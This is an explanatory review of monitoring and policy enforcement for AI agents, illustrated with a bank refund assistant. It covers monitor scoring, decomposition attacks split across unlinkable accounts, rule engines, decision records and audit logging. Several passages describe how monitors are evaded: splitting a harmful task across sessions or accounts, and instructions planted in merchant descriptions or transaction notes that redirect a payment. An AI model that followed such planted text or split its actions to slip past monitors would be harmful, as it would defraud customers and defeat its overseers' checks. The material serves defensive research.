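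They ranked the monitors by *AUC*, the area under the curve that plots the share of harmful cases caught against the share of harmless cases flagged as the threshold moves. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores have 0.5. Unlike F1, AUC does not depend on how rare harmful cases are. But a high AUC does not guarantee a usable threshold, and AUC does not measure when a flag appears.

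To measure timing, Pramod and colleagues defined a *harm window*, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes with the tool call that accomplishes the attacker's goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window. In one 72-message transcript, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. The median window is 10 messages long for split tasks and 2 for planted instructions.

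The results below are for monitors built on Google's Gemma 4 26B model. The "caught" columns show results when each monitor may flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor judges | Split tasks: AUC | Caught | Caught in window | Planted instructions: AUC | Caught | Caught in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 82% | 62% |
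| The content of the whole conversation so far | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | no usable threshold | – |
| The agent's current action, with the conversation as context | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 99.7% | 95% |
| Quotations about the agent's conduct, picked out of the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 99.5% | 90% |

The monitor that judged content did best on split tasks but was close to chance on planted instructions, because every transcript in that part of the test contains a planted instruction, which the agent ignores in the harmless ones. A monitor that checks for malicious content therefore flags both harmful and harmless transcripts. Even at its strictest setting, this one flagged 63% of the harmless transcripts. Prompting the same model to judge the agent's action instead raised the AUC from 0.52 to 0.99. The validator models also did worse on planted instructions, with Llama Guard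 4 falling from 0.91 to 0.80 and Qwen3Guard from 0.90 to 0.63. Giving Llama Guard a policy list written for the benchmark did not change its score of 0.80.

In the top row of the table, a monitor without any history still reached 0.90 on split tasks. The argument about identical messages doesn't apply here, because the harmless transcripts in this benchmark carry out different tasks from the harmful ones and so contain different messages. The agent also took at least one concretely harmful action in all but 105 of the 1,164 harmful split-task transcripts, which a check on single actions could detect. Such a check is worth having when an attack contains a visibly harmful step, but the benchmark provides little evidence about attacks that contain none.

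### Flags at the wrong moment

A late flag is a failure because the bank cannot easily recover money that has left, and nobody can recall data that an attacker has received. Pramod and colleagues also count an early flag as a failure, because the agent has not yet done anything harmful and a block may interrupt legitimate work. If early flags were not penalised, a monitor could score well by flagging the opening message of every long conversation on a sensitive subject.

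On split tasks, the best monitor placed its first flag in the window only 50% of the time, and that figure is inflated because the researchers chose the threshold on the same transcripts they scored. With a threshold fixed in advance, the share fell to 38%, and for the monitor that judged the current action it fell from 43% to 21%. Nearly all the mistimed flags were early, with at most 3% late.

Many of the early flags were reasonable. Of the 21 the researchers inspected, 18 were on preparation that the labelling rules deliberately exclude from the window, two were on steps that were already harmful, and one was on a harmless step. Whether an early flag is acceptable to an operator depends on what action it triggers. The bank could sensibly send a suspicious preparation step to a fraud analyst, but closing sessions at that point would annoy many honest customers.

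Refusals caused another kind of false alarm. In 1,644 of the transcripts, the agent started on a split task and then declined to continue. When it declined at the start of the harm window, the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts on most models. The monitor that judged content usually flagged the refusal itself, apparently because a message explaining why a task looks like fraud also confirms that it does.

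These figures come from synthetic data. One Gemma model wrote all the agents' messages and tool results after the starting material, and language models labelled where harm began in the split tasks. When two models labelled the same 40 transcripts, they chose exactly the same message in 67.5% of them. The 10% allowance for false alarms is also very loose for a real service. With a 2% allowance, five of the six combinations of the three main Gemma monitors with the two kinds of attack had no usable threshold.

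### Grouping sessions from different accounts

Each transcript in that benchmark contains a whole attack, but an attacker with several accounts can split an attack so that no single transcript contains all of it. Brown and colleagues built such an attack on cybersecurity exercises to test defences against it. At modest false-positive rates, an ordinary monitor caught essentially every task the attacker split within one conversation, but only about 20% of those split across accounts.

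Reading everything together takes too much computation to be a practical remedy. A monitor that rereads the whole conversation at every message performs 2,628 message reads over a 72-message transcript, and a large service has many thousands of conversations under way. Brown and colleagues instead propose a stateful monitor that retrieves the few earlier sessions that seem related to the current one.

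An ordinary monitor first gives the new request a suspicion score between 0 and 1, using the conversation it belongs to. The system then converts that conversation into an embedding e and compares it with the centre c of each existing cluster of earlier conversations. It chooses the cluster j for which

e · c_j

is largest, which is the cluster closest in meaning. If even the closest is too far away, the conversation starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the cluster and moves the centre slightly. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations, whichever accounts they came from.

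The system calls a second check only if the new request is fairly suspicious by itself or if the highest scores in its cluster add up to more than a set threshold. A language model then reads the request alongside the most suspicious related conversations and allows or refuses it. This is a cascade in which evidence from other people's sessions can trigger the slower second check. Because the system compares each request with a limited number of cluster centres and seldom calls the second check, the extra delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic.

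Brown and colleagues hid the attacks among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations:

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful, several settings | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary, stricter | 85.0% | 9.01% |
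| 100 | Stateful, stricter | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The last two rows are the clearest comparison because both monitors caught the same share of attacks, but the stateful one refused fewer than half as many harmless conversations. It also detected attacks about 30% earlier. With 100 times as much harmless traffic, the reported detection time fell from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. But the calculation counts a missed attack at its full length, so part of the gain comes from catching more attacks rather than catching the same ones sooner.

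The researchers report that the advantage persists but narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The table does not measure this narrowing directly, because its rows for the two traffic levels have different false-positive rates. In a stream of 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, a false-positive rate of 1.47% means refusing about 400 harmless conversations. A bank's traffic probably contains far fewer than one harmful conversation in a hundred, so a bank would do better to use a monitor like this to find cases for analysts than to block conversations automatically.

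Six testers with full knowledge of the monitor then attacked it for two months. They found that related requests could end up in neighbouring clusters, and that ambiguous old cases could stay in a cluster and cause false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the design to reduce both problems. The monitor also unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people who develop a jailbreak tend to try variants of it in several sessions. Brown and colleagues still conclude that keeping state does not solve the problem, because a determined attacker can make the pieces too dissimilar for the monitor to link.

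In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about a monitor that uses no identity data. They trained an embedding model to place the pieces of one harmful goal close together even when their wording has little in common. TwinGate blocks a request that lands near an earlier one in this space. If the request closely repeats an earlier one, TwinGate instead copies the earlier decision. On unseen goals, it blocked at least one piece in more than 76% of attacks while flagging under 0.2% of harmless requests. An attacker who knew the system in detail succeeded 18% of the time. These strong results depend on harmless users seldom asking for the same pieces as the attacker.

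### When the service cannot link the requests

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed that advantage in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. They call the requests that a service can connect to one user a *linkable group*, and the requests whose answers reach one party an *access coalition*. If one person uses five accounts that the service can't connect, their requests form five linkable groups but one access coalition.

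Suppose three accounts each ask one harmless question. The accounts may belong to three strangers, or to one person who will combine the answers. The service's records are identical in both cases, so no monitor can tell them apart. Examining the model's answers, embeddings or activations doesn't help, because the service computes them from the same records and none shows where the answers go.

Sun and colleagues then calculate the best that any monitor could do. They assume that the attacker tries each request once, and that for every attack request there are harmless ones for the same thing which the monitor cannot tell apart from it. The lowest achievable rate of attack success is

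max(0, 1 − B/D)

where B is the average number of harmless requests that the monitor blocks during an attack. For a single task, D is the number of harmless requests that match its least requested step.

For example, an attack might need three answers, which 10, 20 and 40 honest users also request. Blocking any one answer stops the attack, so the monitor should block the one that only 10 honest users request. If it always blocks that answer, the attack fails and all 10 are refused. If it blocks it half the time, at random, it refuses 5 honest users on average and the attack succeeds half the time, which matches 1 − 5/10. No monitor can improve on this trade-off without new information.

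Recognisable accounts supply such information. In a calculation based on the researchers' own test set, honest users who asked for the same things as the attacker kept stable identities, while the attacker used new ones. A monitor could then stop every attack by blocking newcomers at certain steps, which also blocked about 0.8% of the matching harmless requests. When honest users also arrived under new identities, that share rose to 17.5%. Retries make the monitor less effective even when honest users keep stable identities. If it may block 1% of the matching harmless requests, the attacker succeeds 37% of the time with two attempts per step and 92% with sixteen.

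The experiments used 91 programming tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of functionality. Five of the eight scoring methods separated requests for those pieces from unrelated traffic very well, with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99. But once the researchers removed a stock opening phrase that gave away the honest requests, none of the eight methods could reliably separate them from the attacker's requests for the same pieces. Their AUCs were between 0.49 and 0.54, as the argument about identical messages predicts.

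The researchers then allowed each policy to block at most 1% of the matching harmless requests and 0.5% of other traffic. All ten policies, including one with no defence, either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded a limit. The best practical policy within both limits let 97.6% of attacks succeed on the main test set. TwinGate and a monitor modelled on Brown and colleagues' design blocked nothing at the settings that met the limits.

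A further comparison traces the failure to missing information about which requests belonged together, rather than to poor understanding of each request. One policy had perfect information about which piece each request asked for. When it kept one record for all users, no attack succeeded, but it blocked 22% of the matching harmless requests. When it kept a separate record for each account, it blocked no harmless requests, but an attacker with fresh accounts always succeeded. A hypothetical policy that had information about who would combine the answers stopped every attack and blocked nobody else.

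These are worst-case conditions. Sun and colleagues built the matching requests deliberately, and public data do not show how often honest users ask for the same pieces as attackers. A service where such overlap is rare could do much better, as TwinGate did in its own test. Where overlap is common, the proof shows that an operator should look for improvement in reliable identities, obstacles to creating new ones, limits on retries, narrow permissions for tools, and control over what users can do with the answers.

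The bank has more ways to limit misuse spread across several requests than an anonymous chat service does. It has verified its customers' identities, new accounts take time to open, and improper payments go through a tool it controls. Keeping a refund total for each verified customer links related requests without judging their wording. This would miss a fraudster who uses several customers' accounts, unless the bank also totalled refunds by another link, such as the receiving account. The bank has much less control over how people use its assistant's answers to general questions, because they can combine those answers anywhere once they have read them.

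## How is a policy decision made and recorded?

To enforce its refund limit, the bank needs software that compares the refund total with the limit before the money moves. Suppose a customer has received two refunds of 450 euros today and asks for a third. The assistant produces a tool call, the enforcement point around the refund tool holds the call, and the decision point receives a request to evaluate it.

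### From a tool call to an answer

The decision point first collects facts about the customer, the assistant, the refund and the account, along with the total already refunded today, 900 euros. It also collects scores from the per-request layer, such as a validator model's estimate of the probability that the conversation involves fraud.

The tool call is only a proposal, so the customer's identity should come from the login system and the total from the payments database, never from text the assistant wrote. *ActGov* (2026) separates two kinds of fact. Ordinary software computes the first kind from structured system data, as with the 900 euros. A language model extracts the second kind from text by choosing from a fixed list of values. For example, the bank could use it to identify whether a customer is reporting a stolen card.

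The facts must also be up to date. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes FORGE, a policy monitor that delays each decision until it has received every earlier event that could have influenced the action. Without this delay, the bank could judge the third refund before adding the second to the total.

Next, the decision point evaluates the rules. Each rule pairs a condition with an outcome, and several rules can match the same action. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, combine them in a fixed order of precedence:

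- deny, if any matching rule denies;
- otherwise send the action to a person, if any matching rule requires review, if required evidence is missing, or if no rule matches at all;
- otherwise allow.

Because denials take precedence, the order of the rules in the file doesn't matter, and nobody can cancel a prohibition by adding a permissive rule. The system wrongly allowed 21% of the paper's 60,000 synthetic cases when the researchers removed this precedence, and 13% when they stopped sending unmatched actions to review. The researchers built the cases around these features, so the figures illustrate what each feature does but are weak evidence of how often real traffic would need it.

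In FORGE, a denial also overrides other matching rules, but the operator chooses what happens when no rule matches. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) applies the first matching rule in a fixed list and denies anything the list does not cover. This is just as predictable, but the order of the rules is part of the policy, so an edit in the wrong place can change it.

The bank's limits fit in a few lines:

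```
decide_refund(r):
    lock the daily total for r.customer
    spent = paid today + reserved today

    if r.account is not r.customer's:        answer = DENY, "wrong account"
    else if r.amount > 500:                  answer = DENY, "over 500 per refund"
    else if spent + r.amount > 1000:         answer = DENY, "over 1,000 per day"
    else if fraud score missing or >= 0.80:  answer = ESCALATE, "possible fraud"
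    else:                                    answer = ALLOW, "within limits"

    if answer is ALLOW: reserve r.amount
    save record(r, spent, fraud score, policy version, answer)
    unlock the total and return answer
```

The third refund would raise the total from 900 to 1,350, so the function denies it. The lock and the reservation prevent two simultaneous requests from both passing against the same old total. If the database cannot supply the total, the function should deny or escalate the request, because treating a missing total as zero would remove the limit.

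Even a rule this short forces the bank to settle questions that its written policy may leave open. A refund of exactly 1,000 euros would pass, because the test is "over 1,000" and not "1,000 or more". The bank also has to decide when "today" begins for a customer in another time zone.

### Conditions and approvals

A policy decision can approve a request with conditions. Al Mandalawi, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Aware Generative AI for Safe, Auditable Data Access Governance*, give the example of an analyst who asks for a year of transactions to train a model that predicts which customers will leave. Their system approves the request on the condition that the analyst receives tokens in place of personal identifiers and that the data-protection officer agrees before any data leaves the region.

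A condition is effective only if software enforces it reliably. In *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), an approved request receives a signed token that names one action, one resource and one session. The token also has an expiry time and a maximum number of calls, which are 30 seconds and one call for the paper's example payment tool. A separate gateway checks the token just before the tool runs. An assistant with such a token could not reuse the bank's approval the next day.

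Escalating a decision to a person is harder to get right than it looks, because the system must then apply the person's answer to the action. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this at several points. Three language models completed 293 of 300 approved actions and carried out none of 300 rejected ones. The software around the models did worse. Of 59 public workflows built with the automation tool n8n, four carried out the protected action after a person had chosen "Reject". Three of them never checked the answer, and the fourth followed its rejection branch but wrote "Approved" in the status field.

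A system can also store an approval without carrying out the approved action. CrewAI, an agent framework, left 336 of 672 approved actions undone after a pause, although it had stored every approval. Those runs reused 42 original proposals in settings designed to stress the software, so the 50% failure rate doesn't estimate how often this happens in everyday use.

An approval can also go out of date. In another of these tests, a person approved a transfer on condition that a reserve remained in the account, and a different payment then used up the reserve. The agent framework made the transfer anyway in all four trials with each model. So when a bank clerk approves a refund the morning after the request, the decision point should rerun the rules with the current total.

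### Policy languages and rules about where data has been

Many operators write their rules in a policy language rather than in application code, so that staff can review, test and version them separately. Two common choices are Rego, the language of the general-purpose engine Open Policy Agent, and Cedar, Amazon's language for authorisation. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* classes both as tools for decisions that depend on identity, group membership and the attributes of a resource, and need little or no history. They can still handle the daily limit, because the bank's software can compute the day's total and pass it in as an attribute.

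Some rules can't be expressed with a number alone. Suppose a merchant's payment description contains a planted instruction to e-mail the customer's transactions to an outside address. The assistant reads the description and the transaction list, writes a summary and tries to send it. The bank normally allows the assistant to read either text and to send e-mail, but it wants to forbid any outgoing message that outside text has influenced and that also contains private data.

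FORGE expresses such rules in Datalog, a language originally designed for querying databases, in which a rule can refer to itself. A version for the bank, in plain words, would be:

```
tainted(x)   if x is text from outside the bank
tainted(x)   if x depends on y, and tainted(y)
private(x)   if x is customer data
private(x)   if x depends on y, and private(y)
deny(a)      if a sends data out of the bank, and tainted(a), and private(a)
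```

The second and fourth lines pass labels from each item to whatever depends on it. The e-mail depends on the summary, and the summary depends on both the merchant's description and the transaction list, so both labels reach the e-mail and the last line blocks it. The chain can be any length and pass through several agents. To follow it, FORGE keeps a graph in which each message, tool call and tool result is a point, with an arrow to every later event that it may have influenced. The median decision took under a millisecond in the paper's customer-service tests.

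The arrows are hard to draw accurately because nobody can tell which part of its input a model used. FORGE therefore assumes that each output depends on everything the model had received. That assumption is safe, but after the assistant has read one merchant's description, every later step carries the "tainted" label.

The paper measured how much security policies reduce task completion on AgentDojo, a standard set of office, travel and banking tasks with planted instructions. An agent whose only defence was having the user's request repeated to it completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks, and 14.1% of attacks on it succeeded. A strict policy that forbade consequential actions after any contact with untrusted text cut successful attacks to 0.6%, but also cut completed tasks to 33.2%. A finer policy based decisions on whether the user had requested the particular effect and whether the destination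 came from an acceptable source. Under this policy, 0.9% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 62.5% of tasks. Both policies ran on the same engine, so the difference between their results came from the rules.

FORGE's guarantee covers only the policy it receives. Operators can have a language model translate a written policy into Datalog, but the translation may drop a clause or invent one, so someone has to check it. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found similar gaps when they examined the attacks that got past their own system. In some attacks the attacker had chosen a value that the policy did not protect, and in others the value had arrived through a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. Their system also includes a tool for checking policies before deployment. In a customer-service policy, it found a delete function that no agent could use because two rules contradicted each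 other.

### What a decision record contains

A *decision record* should let somebody who was not there work out what the decision point knew, which rules it applied and what it answered. For the third refund, the record might look like this:

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Interaction, session, tool call, customer, assistant | Connect the decision to the messages before it and any payment after it |
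| Proposed action | Refund of 450 euros for one named transaction | Fixes exactly what the decision covered |
| Facts used | 900 euros already refunded, with the time of reading | Let a reviewer repeat the calculation |
| Policy version | Refund policy 12, with its hash | Identifies the rules then in force |
| Filter scores | Fraud score 0.12, model version 3.1, threshold 0.80 | Show what the per-request layer contributed |
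| Outcome | Deny | Tells the enforcement point what to do |
| Reason | "Over 1,000 per day" | Explains the refusal to the customer, the assistant and an auditor |
| Approver | None | Names the person responsible after an escalation, and what they approved |

A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing even one character of the policy changes its hash, which reveals an edit to the rules even if the editor forgets to change the version number.

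The record should include the model version and threshold with the filter score, because the score means little alone. After retraining, a validator model may give the same conversation 0.40 instead of 0.12. If the bank had set its threshold at 0.10 that week, the system would have sent an otherwise permitted refund to a clerk at a score of 0.12. An auditor who finds only "fraud score: 0.12" in the record cannot tell whether the system followed its rule.

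With the facts and the policy version stored, the bank can replay a decision by running the old request through the old rules and checking that the answer is the same. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also suggest running stored requests through a proposed policy before it goes live. The bank would then get a list of the refunds that the policy would newly allow, deny or escalate, which is much easier to review than a change in the text of a rule.

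*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026), a design paper from a company that builds such a system, proposes that the record of an approval should note whether the approval could have stopped the action. In some set-ups the governance layer holds the action until a person answers, but in others it receives notice of the action only afterwards, so an "approved" entry there records an opinion about a completed action.

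A decision is also different from its effect, since an allowed payment can still fail. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) therefore records proposed and executed actions separately, so that an investigator can distinguish what a model attempted from what the system did. The bank also needs this distinction so that it can subtract failed refunds from the customer's daily total.

### Writing the decision and the record together

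In many programs, one function makes a decision and another logs it later. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao point out two ways this can go wrong. A programmer may forget the logging call on one path, so some decisions are never recorded. Or the logging function may gather the details again and get them wrong, for example by rereading the customer's total after it has changed.

Their system builds the decision and the record in the same branch of code, from the same variables. When it approves a request, it puts the record's identifier into the token before signing it. The gateway will not run the tool without a valid token, and every token points to the record of the decision behind it. The bank's pseudocode follows only the first part of this design, building the record from the decision's variables. All five outcomes pass through one "save record" line, which stores the `spent` and `answer`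 that the function used.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao argue for this design but do not measure how many errors it prevents. Their argument that it prevents missing and mismatched records is persuasive, but the design does not stop someone from later deleting or altering a record. That protection depends on how the record reaches protected storage.

### Rules in the prompt and rules outside the model

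Operators would not need any of this machinery if they could rely on the model to follow rules in the system prompt. Several experiments have compared the two approaches, and some provide much stronger evidence than others.

*SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) tested two language models on 200 real, closed cases from a financial-sector security team. The models wrote a response plan for each case, choosing from five actions. Two of these, isolating a machine and restoring one, needed approval, and a plan broke the policy if it included either without an approval on file. Each model planned every case twice, once with the rules in the prompt and once without.

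| Model | Plans breaking the policy, no rules in prompt | With rules in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |

The same text slightly helped one model and made the other much worse. Perhaps naming the restricted actions in the rules made Claude more likely to include them, but the experiment did not test for a cause. A rule-based checker outside the models then removed all 466 offending actions from the 800 plans.

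Barbieri and colleagues report that this removal did no harm, because the plans still contained as many of the human analysts' own actions as before. But 431 of the 466 removed actions were restorations, which the analysts' recorded plans never included, so removing them could not have lowered that number. The test also exercised only the checker's approval rules, not its rules on mandatory steps and the order of steps.

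*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* provides a cleaner comparison. It tested three models on simulated customer service for an airline (50 tasks) and a shop (114 tasks), with four attempts at each task. The agent had the company's full written policy in its prompt both with and without FORGE, which enforced a Datalog version of the policy outside the prompt. With FORGE, the share of successful attempts rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop. Blocking actions improved the results because FORGE returns the reason for a refusal, which lets the agent correct itself. The effect varied by model. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 rose from 63% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro slipped from 82.5% to 81%.

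*Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026), from the AI laboratory of the bank Santander, reports much larger gains. The researchers generated 300 synthetic cases, such as credit applications and fraud alerts, and had Llama 3.1 70B approve, approve with conditions, escalate, defer or decline each one. When the model had only a written policy, accuracy was 42%, and 27% of deferrals were too vague to help a human reviewer. In a second version, fixed rules decided the clear cases, for example by declining any customer with a sanctions flag and a risk score above 0.9, and further checks constrained the model on the rest. Accuracy rose to 91%, and the share of vague deferrals fell to 7%.

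Both figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers gave every rule-generated deferral a perfect score without examining it, and about 41% of the deferrals that the model itself wrote under the stricter system were still vague. The baseline difference in vague deferrals could also be due to chance. The accuracy figure favours any system that uses rules, because another set of rules determined the correct answers from the same data fields.

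The fixed rules cannot explain the whole improvement either. They decided 32.7% of the cases, so they could have added at most 32.7 percentage points to accuracy, which rose by 48.7. At least 16 points must have come from the other changes, such as having the model generate three candidate answers and retry weak explanations. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the combined changes than for moving rules out of the prompt.

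Al Mandalawi and colleagues' test of a data-access system isolates the effect of that change better, but it covers only 14 cases. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash read each request with the relevant policies and decided 10 cases correctly. The researchers then applied fixed prohibitions to the same answers, without running the model again, and 13 decisions were correct. In all three corrected cases, the model had conditionally approved a request that it should have denied. One was a request to share data with an outside company that had signed no agreement.

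That is a plausible weakness, since a helpful model will tend to favour answering yes. But the 95% confidence intervals, 45–88% before and 69–99% after, overlap widely. If the prohibitions were equally likely to spoil a correct answer or fix a wrong one, all three changes would still be in the same direction a quarter of the time.

A rule in the prompt may also be gone by the time the model acts. Agents accumulate long histories, and the software that assembles each prompt drops or summarises older text to make room. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, replayed nearly 2,000 steps from recorded agent runs while artificially making space scarcer. Rules in the protected system section survived throughout, but rules given early in the task as ordinary messages did not always survive. Depending on the software, these rules disappeared, were weakened in a summary, or survived only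 because the prompt exceeded its budget.

How often this happens in practice is unknown. The fullest recorded run used only about 11% of the available space on its own. In a separate test of 90 runs on five models, the agents proposed no unsafe actions, even where the rule had gone missing. So the study shows that prompt rules can vanish, but not that agents then misbehave. That risk is still a good reason to keep permissions in a database. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends the same for approvals and counts of completed actions, because a retry can cut off or repeat the part of the conversation that mentions them.

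These results justify enforcing hard limits outside the model, mainly because prompt rules had erratic effects in SOCpilot and the airline agents broke rules they had been given. Keeping the rules in the prompt is still useful, because an assistant with the daily limit in its prompt can explain it to the customer instead of proposing a refund that the decision point will refuse.

### Fixed rules or a model as judge

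If the decision is made outside the assistant, the bank still has to choose what makes it. The bank could use fixed rules, or it could give the policy and the proposed action to a second language model and ask whether the action is allowed.

The main argument for fixed rules is that their decisions are repeatable. The same facts and policy version produce the same answer, which can be traced to the line that produced it. Barbieri and colleagues rejected a model judge for their checker for this reason, since it would have added a second unpredictable component that itself needed auditing. An attack that deceives the agent can also deceive a judge. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a user, Alice, asks her agent to refund Bob 1,500 dollars, but an attacker, Eve, has planted a note in Alice's transaction history with instructions to send the money to Eve instead. If the judge also reads the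 note, it may approve the payment. Rules are also faster. In *VeriWeave Govern*, Open Policy Agent took about 2 milliseconds per decision and a model judge took 1.34 seconds, although the two ran on different set-ups.

The drawback of such rules is that somebody has to foresee each situation. A rule that permits payments in general would let Eve's payment through, and a list of approved payees would block a payment to Bob if Alice had never paid him before. A model can determine from the request that Alice named Bob.

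Mohsenzadegan and colleagues compared the two on 150 invented cases based on EU and Austrian law. Two people worked separately and agreed on every case, labelling 80 to allow, 20 to send for review and 50 to deny.

| Decision-maker | Correct | Wrongly allowed | Allowable cases sent to review | Prohibited cases sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Policy Agent, Cedar and VeriWeave (each) | 80.0% | 0 | 30 | 0 |
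| Gemma 4 31B as judge | 97.3% | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The model did clearly better than the three rule engines, and it was no worse on the most serious error, wrongly allowing an action. But the rule engines had identical scores because their policies were equivalent. Their 30 errors match the 30 cases that the policy's developers had originally marked for review and the two annotators would have allowed. The comparison therefore tests the model against only one cautious set of rules, and a better set might have closed much of the gap.

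The safety result for the model is also limited evidence, because it rests on only 70 cases that the model should not have allowed. A judge that wrongly allowed 2% of such cases in the long run would still have about a one-in-four chance of making no mistakes on all 70. The researchers wrote attacks, such as forged signatures and misleading documents, but for a different test, which they did not run on Gemma.

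For the bank, 30 needless reviews in 80 would be a serious problem. Clerks who spend their day approving obviously acceptable refunds may stop reading carefully, which would weaken the only check meant for difficult cases.

*MetaPermit* splits the decision between a language model and a fixed list of rules. The model answers five fixed questions about each tool call, such as whether the user wants an action at all and whether the request justifies the details of the call. The rules then turn the answers into a decision. For the payment to Eve, the model reports that the recipient does not match Alice's request, so the rule for mismatched details denies the payment. Two of the five questions depend only on what the user typed, so a planted note cannot affect them. Ma and colleagues report that this arrangement gave 31% more consistent decisions than a model that returned the verdict itself,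 and that no malicious tool call went through in their tests. The decision still depends on the model's answers, and if the model wrongly reports that Eve matches the request, the rules will allow the payment.

How much fixed rules help probably depends on the task. *Policy-as-Skill* (2026), from the team behind *VeriWeave Govern*, reports that adding them to a model that advises on company policy raised its accuracy to 61.2%, but the effect varied strongly from task to task. The paper recommends using rules selectively.

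Rules are clearly suited to enforcing the bank's limits, which involve only identities and amounts, and a model to judging whether a customer's story suggests fraud. The pseudocode above combines the two by treating the fraud score as one more fact, which can turn an approval into an escalation but cannot overturn a denial. At worst, a mistaken or manipulated score can then let through a refund that was already within the limits.

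Under that safeguard, the model can only add caution, so it will never reduce the number of needless reviews. To reduce them, the bank would have to identify which escalated refunds its clerks almost always approve, write a narrower rule that allows those refunds, and replay past records to see what else the new rule would let through.

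## How is an audit event emitted so that it can be relied on later?

Building the record from the same variables as the decision keeps the two consistent, but the bank still has to store the record safely. A year later, an auditor may ask why the assistant refused a customer's third refund, or a fraud investigator may ask who approved a payment. By then the server that made the decision may be gone, and the people who ran it may have a reason to alter the record.

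### Records, events and debugging logs

An *audit event* is a message sent to a separate, protected store. It carries a decision record or a report of an action, such as a completed payment. The application should be able to add entries to that store but not edit them. In Shaw's system, the decision point writes each decision directly to the protected store, so the record and the event are one object. Other systems keep the record in the application's own database and send a copy to the protected store.

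Programmers write debugging logs to find faults. They may log one request in a hundred, change the wording between releases and delete everything after a week, and any engineer on the team can usually edit the files. This does little harm in debugging, but an auditor needs a record of every consequential decision, in a stable format, that the people whose work it describes cannot alter.

### Writing before or after the answer

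When the decision point allows a refund, it can save the event before or after it answers the enforcement point. Saving it afterwards is faster, because the program only has to queue the event for a background process to send. But if the machine crashes before the queue empties, the bank will have paid the refund without keeping the event. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) points out that every design must make this choice. A system that answers before it has saved anything cannot guarantee that the evidence will survive a crash.

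An ordinary write to a file is not enough either. The operating system usually holds new data in memory for a while and reports success at once, so a power cut can still erase it. To be safe, the program must *synchronise*, which means asking the system to force the data onto the disk and waiting until it has done so. Beshane measured the cost on one Apple computer with four workers handling requests in parallel:

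| Work done before the answer | Median delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the policy only | 0.001 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Also sign the event and hand it to the operating system | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Also synchronise it to disk | 16 ms | about 242 |

Most of the 16 ms was queueing. Events have to stay in order, so the prototype lets only one worker write at a time. The delay rose from about 4 ms with one worker to about 32 ms with eight, while the number of requests per second hardly changed. The cryptography takes very little time by comparison. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a design for controlling tool calls inside an operating system, reports adding an entry to a tamper-evident log in 0.73 microseconds.

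Shaw measured the same overhead in a complete decision point that stores its events in a database. At low load, saving the event took 12.9 of the 28.6 ms that the server spent on a decision. One customer organisation could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions per second with 99% of answers arriving within half a second. Each write kept the others waiting for about 13 ms. Only about 2.5 ms of that was spent waiting for the disk, and the rest went on exchanging messages with the database and preparing the entry. An operator would therefore gain more from placing the database close to the decision point, or from combining those exchanges, than from buying a faster disk.

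At 58.5 per second, the system could handle about 5 million evenly spaced decisions a day, far more than the number of refunds most banks make. A delay of 13 ms also hardly matters when the language model takes seconds. The bank can easily save the event before making each payment. If it also wanted an event for every message and retrieved document, the volume might justify a queue for those events, since losing one would matter less.

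### Lost, late and duplicate events

Shaw tested whether saving first works under stress by killing, freezing, slowing, disconnecting or filling up parts of the system while it handled requests. The test client kept its own list of the decisions it received, and a checker compared that list with the stored events after each run. The 70 runs covered 13 kinds of fault and a fault-free control. Clients sent 155,946 requests and received 125,112 decisions, and the checker found each decision in the store exactly once.

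Shaw then changed one database setting so that the database reported success before the data had reached the disk, and killed the database in each of five runs. Seven decisions that clients had already received were missing, at least one in every run. With the safe setting, killing the database lost nothing in five runs. If the setting made no difference, the chance that all five runs with losses would be the five with the changed setting is 1 in 252.

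The main test's 125,112 successes and zero failures are weaker evidence than they appear, because an event is at risk only in the fraction of a second around a fault, and most faults occurred only five times. Shaw also built both the system and the checker, ran everything on one laptop and did not test a power cut.

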